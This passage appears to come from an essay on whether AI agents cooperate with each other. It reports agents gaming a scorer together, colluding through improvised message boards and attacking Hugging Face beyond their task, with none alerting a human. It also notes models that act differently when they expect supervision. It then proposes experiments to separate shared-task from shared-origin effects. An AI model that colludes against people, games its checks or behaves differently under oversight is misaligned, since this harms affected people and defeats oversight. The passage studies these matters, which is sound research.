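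Copies of an AI may not cooperate if their goals conflict. For example, copies of Mapper would be rivals if each wanted all ten survey ships. Each ExploitGym agent also had its own goal, to pass its own task, but one agent's success didn't make it harder for the others to pass, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. If only the best 100 out of 1,200 could pass, each agent would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

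The agents' training may also explain their cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have treated requests on the message board as instructions and continued a habit that OpenAI had rewarded. Examining this was outside the investigation's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol also participated, so the agents didn't all have to be copies of one model, but both models came from OpenAI and may have had similar training. METR also mentions improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation.

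I think the shared task explains the most about the agents' behavior. It accounts for their main motive and for how rarely they traded, since agents that all benefit from the same discovery don't need to bargain over it. It doesn't fully explain why agents helped with other agents' individual tasks or kept contributing when their own runs were about to end. A shared origin, collaborative training and a general habit of helping could each explain that, but we can't tell from this incident which ones did.

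The agents' concern for each other didn't extend to the people affected. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. But a search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Although these agents weren't rivals, their behaviour is a small-scale example of the danger that rival AIs might cooperate at people's expense.

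### What a closer test would need

The 2012 claim is about rational agents that have stable, partly conflicting goals and enough power to destroy each other. None of these experiments combines those conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the conflict exists only because the prompt assigns points, and it ends after the tenth round. In the shutdown tasks, the model has power over the peer, but not the other way around. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had real power over other people's computers but almost no reason to use it against each other.

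Researchers could better separate the effects of a shared task and a shared origin on cooperation by changing one condition at a time. They could give groups of agents a harmless task on an isolated network, letting every agent pass in some groups but only one in ten in others. Some groups would contain copies of one model, and others would mix models from several developers. Each agent could spend part of its budget on disabling a rival or making a binding agreement with it. If copies stopped cooperating once passes became scarce, the shared task would seem to matter more than the shared origin. If copies kept cooperating while mixed groups did not, the origin would seem to matter more.

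Today's models don't always act rationally. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated more after its opponent defected, which doesn't maximise its points against any sensible opponent. Its mistakes are therefore weak evidence of what a rational AGI with the same goal would do.

It is even harder to test how AIs would treat each other if they had the power to destroy each other. Nobody could responsibly give them that power for an experiment, so researchers would have to simulate it. Some of the models in the shutdown tasks already behaved differently when they expected supervision, and an AGI that recognised a simulation might refrain from attacking other AIs only while it was in one.
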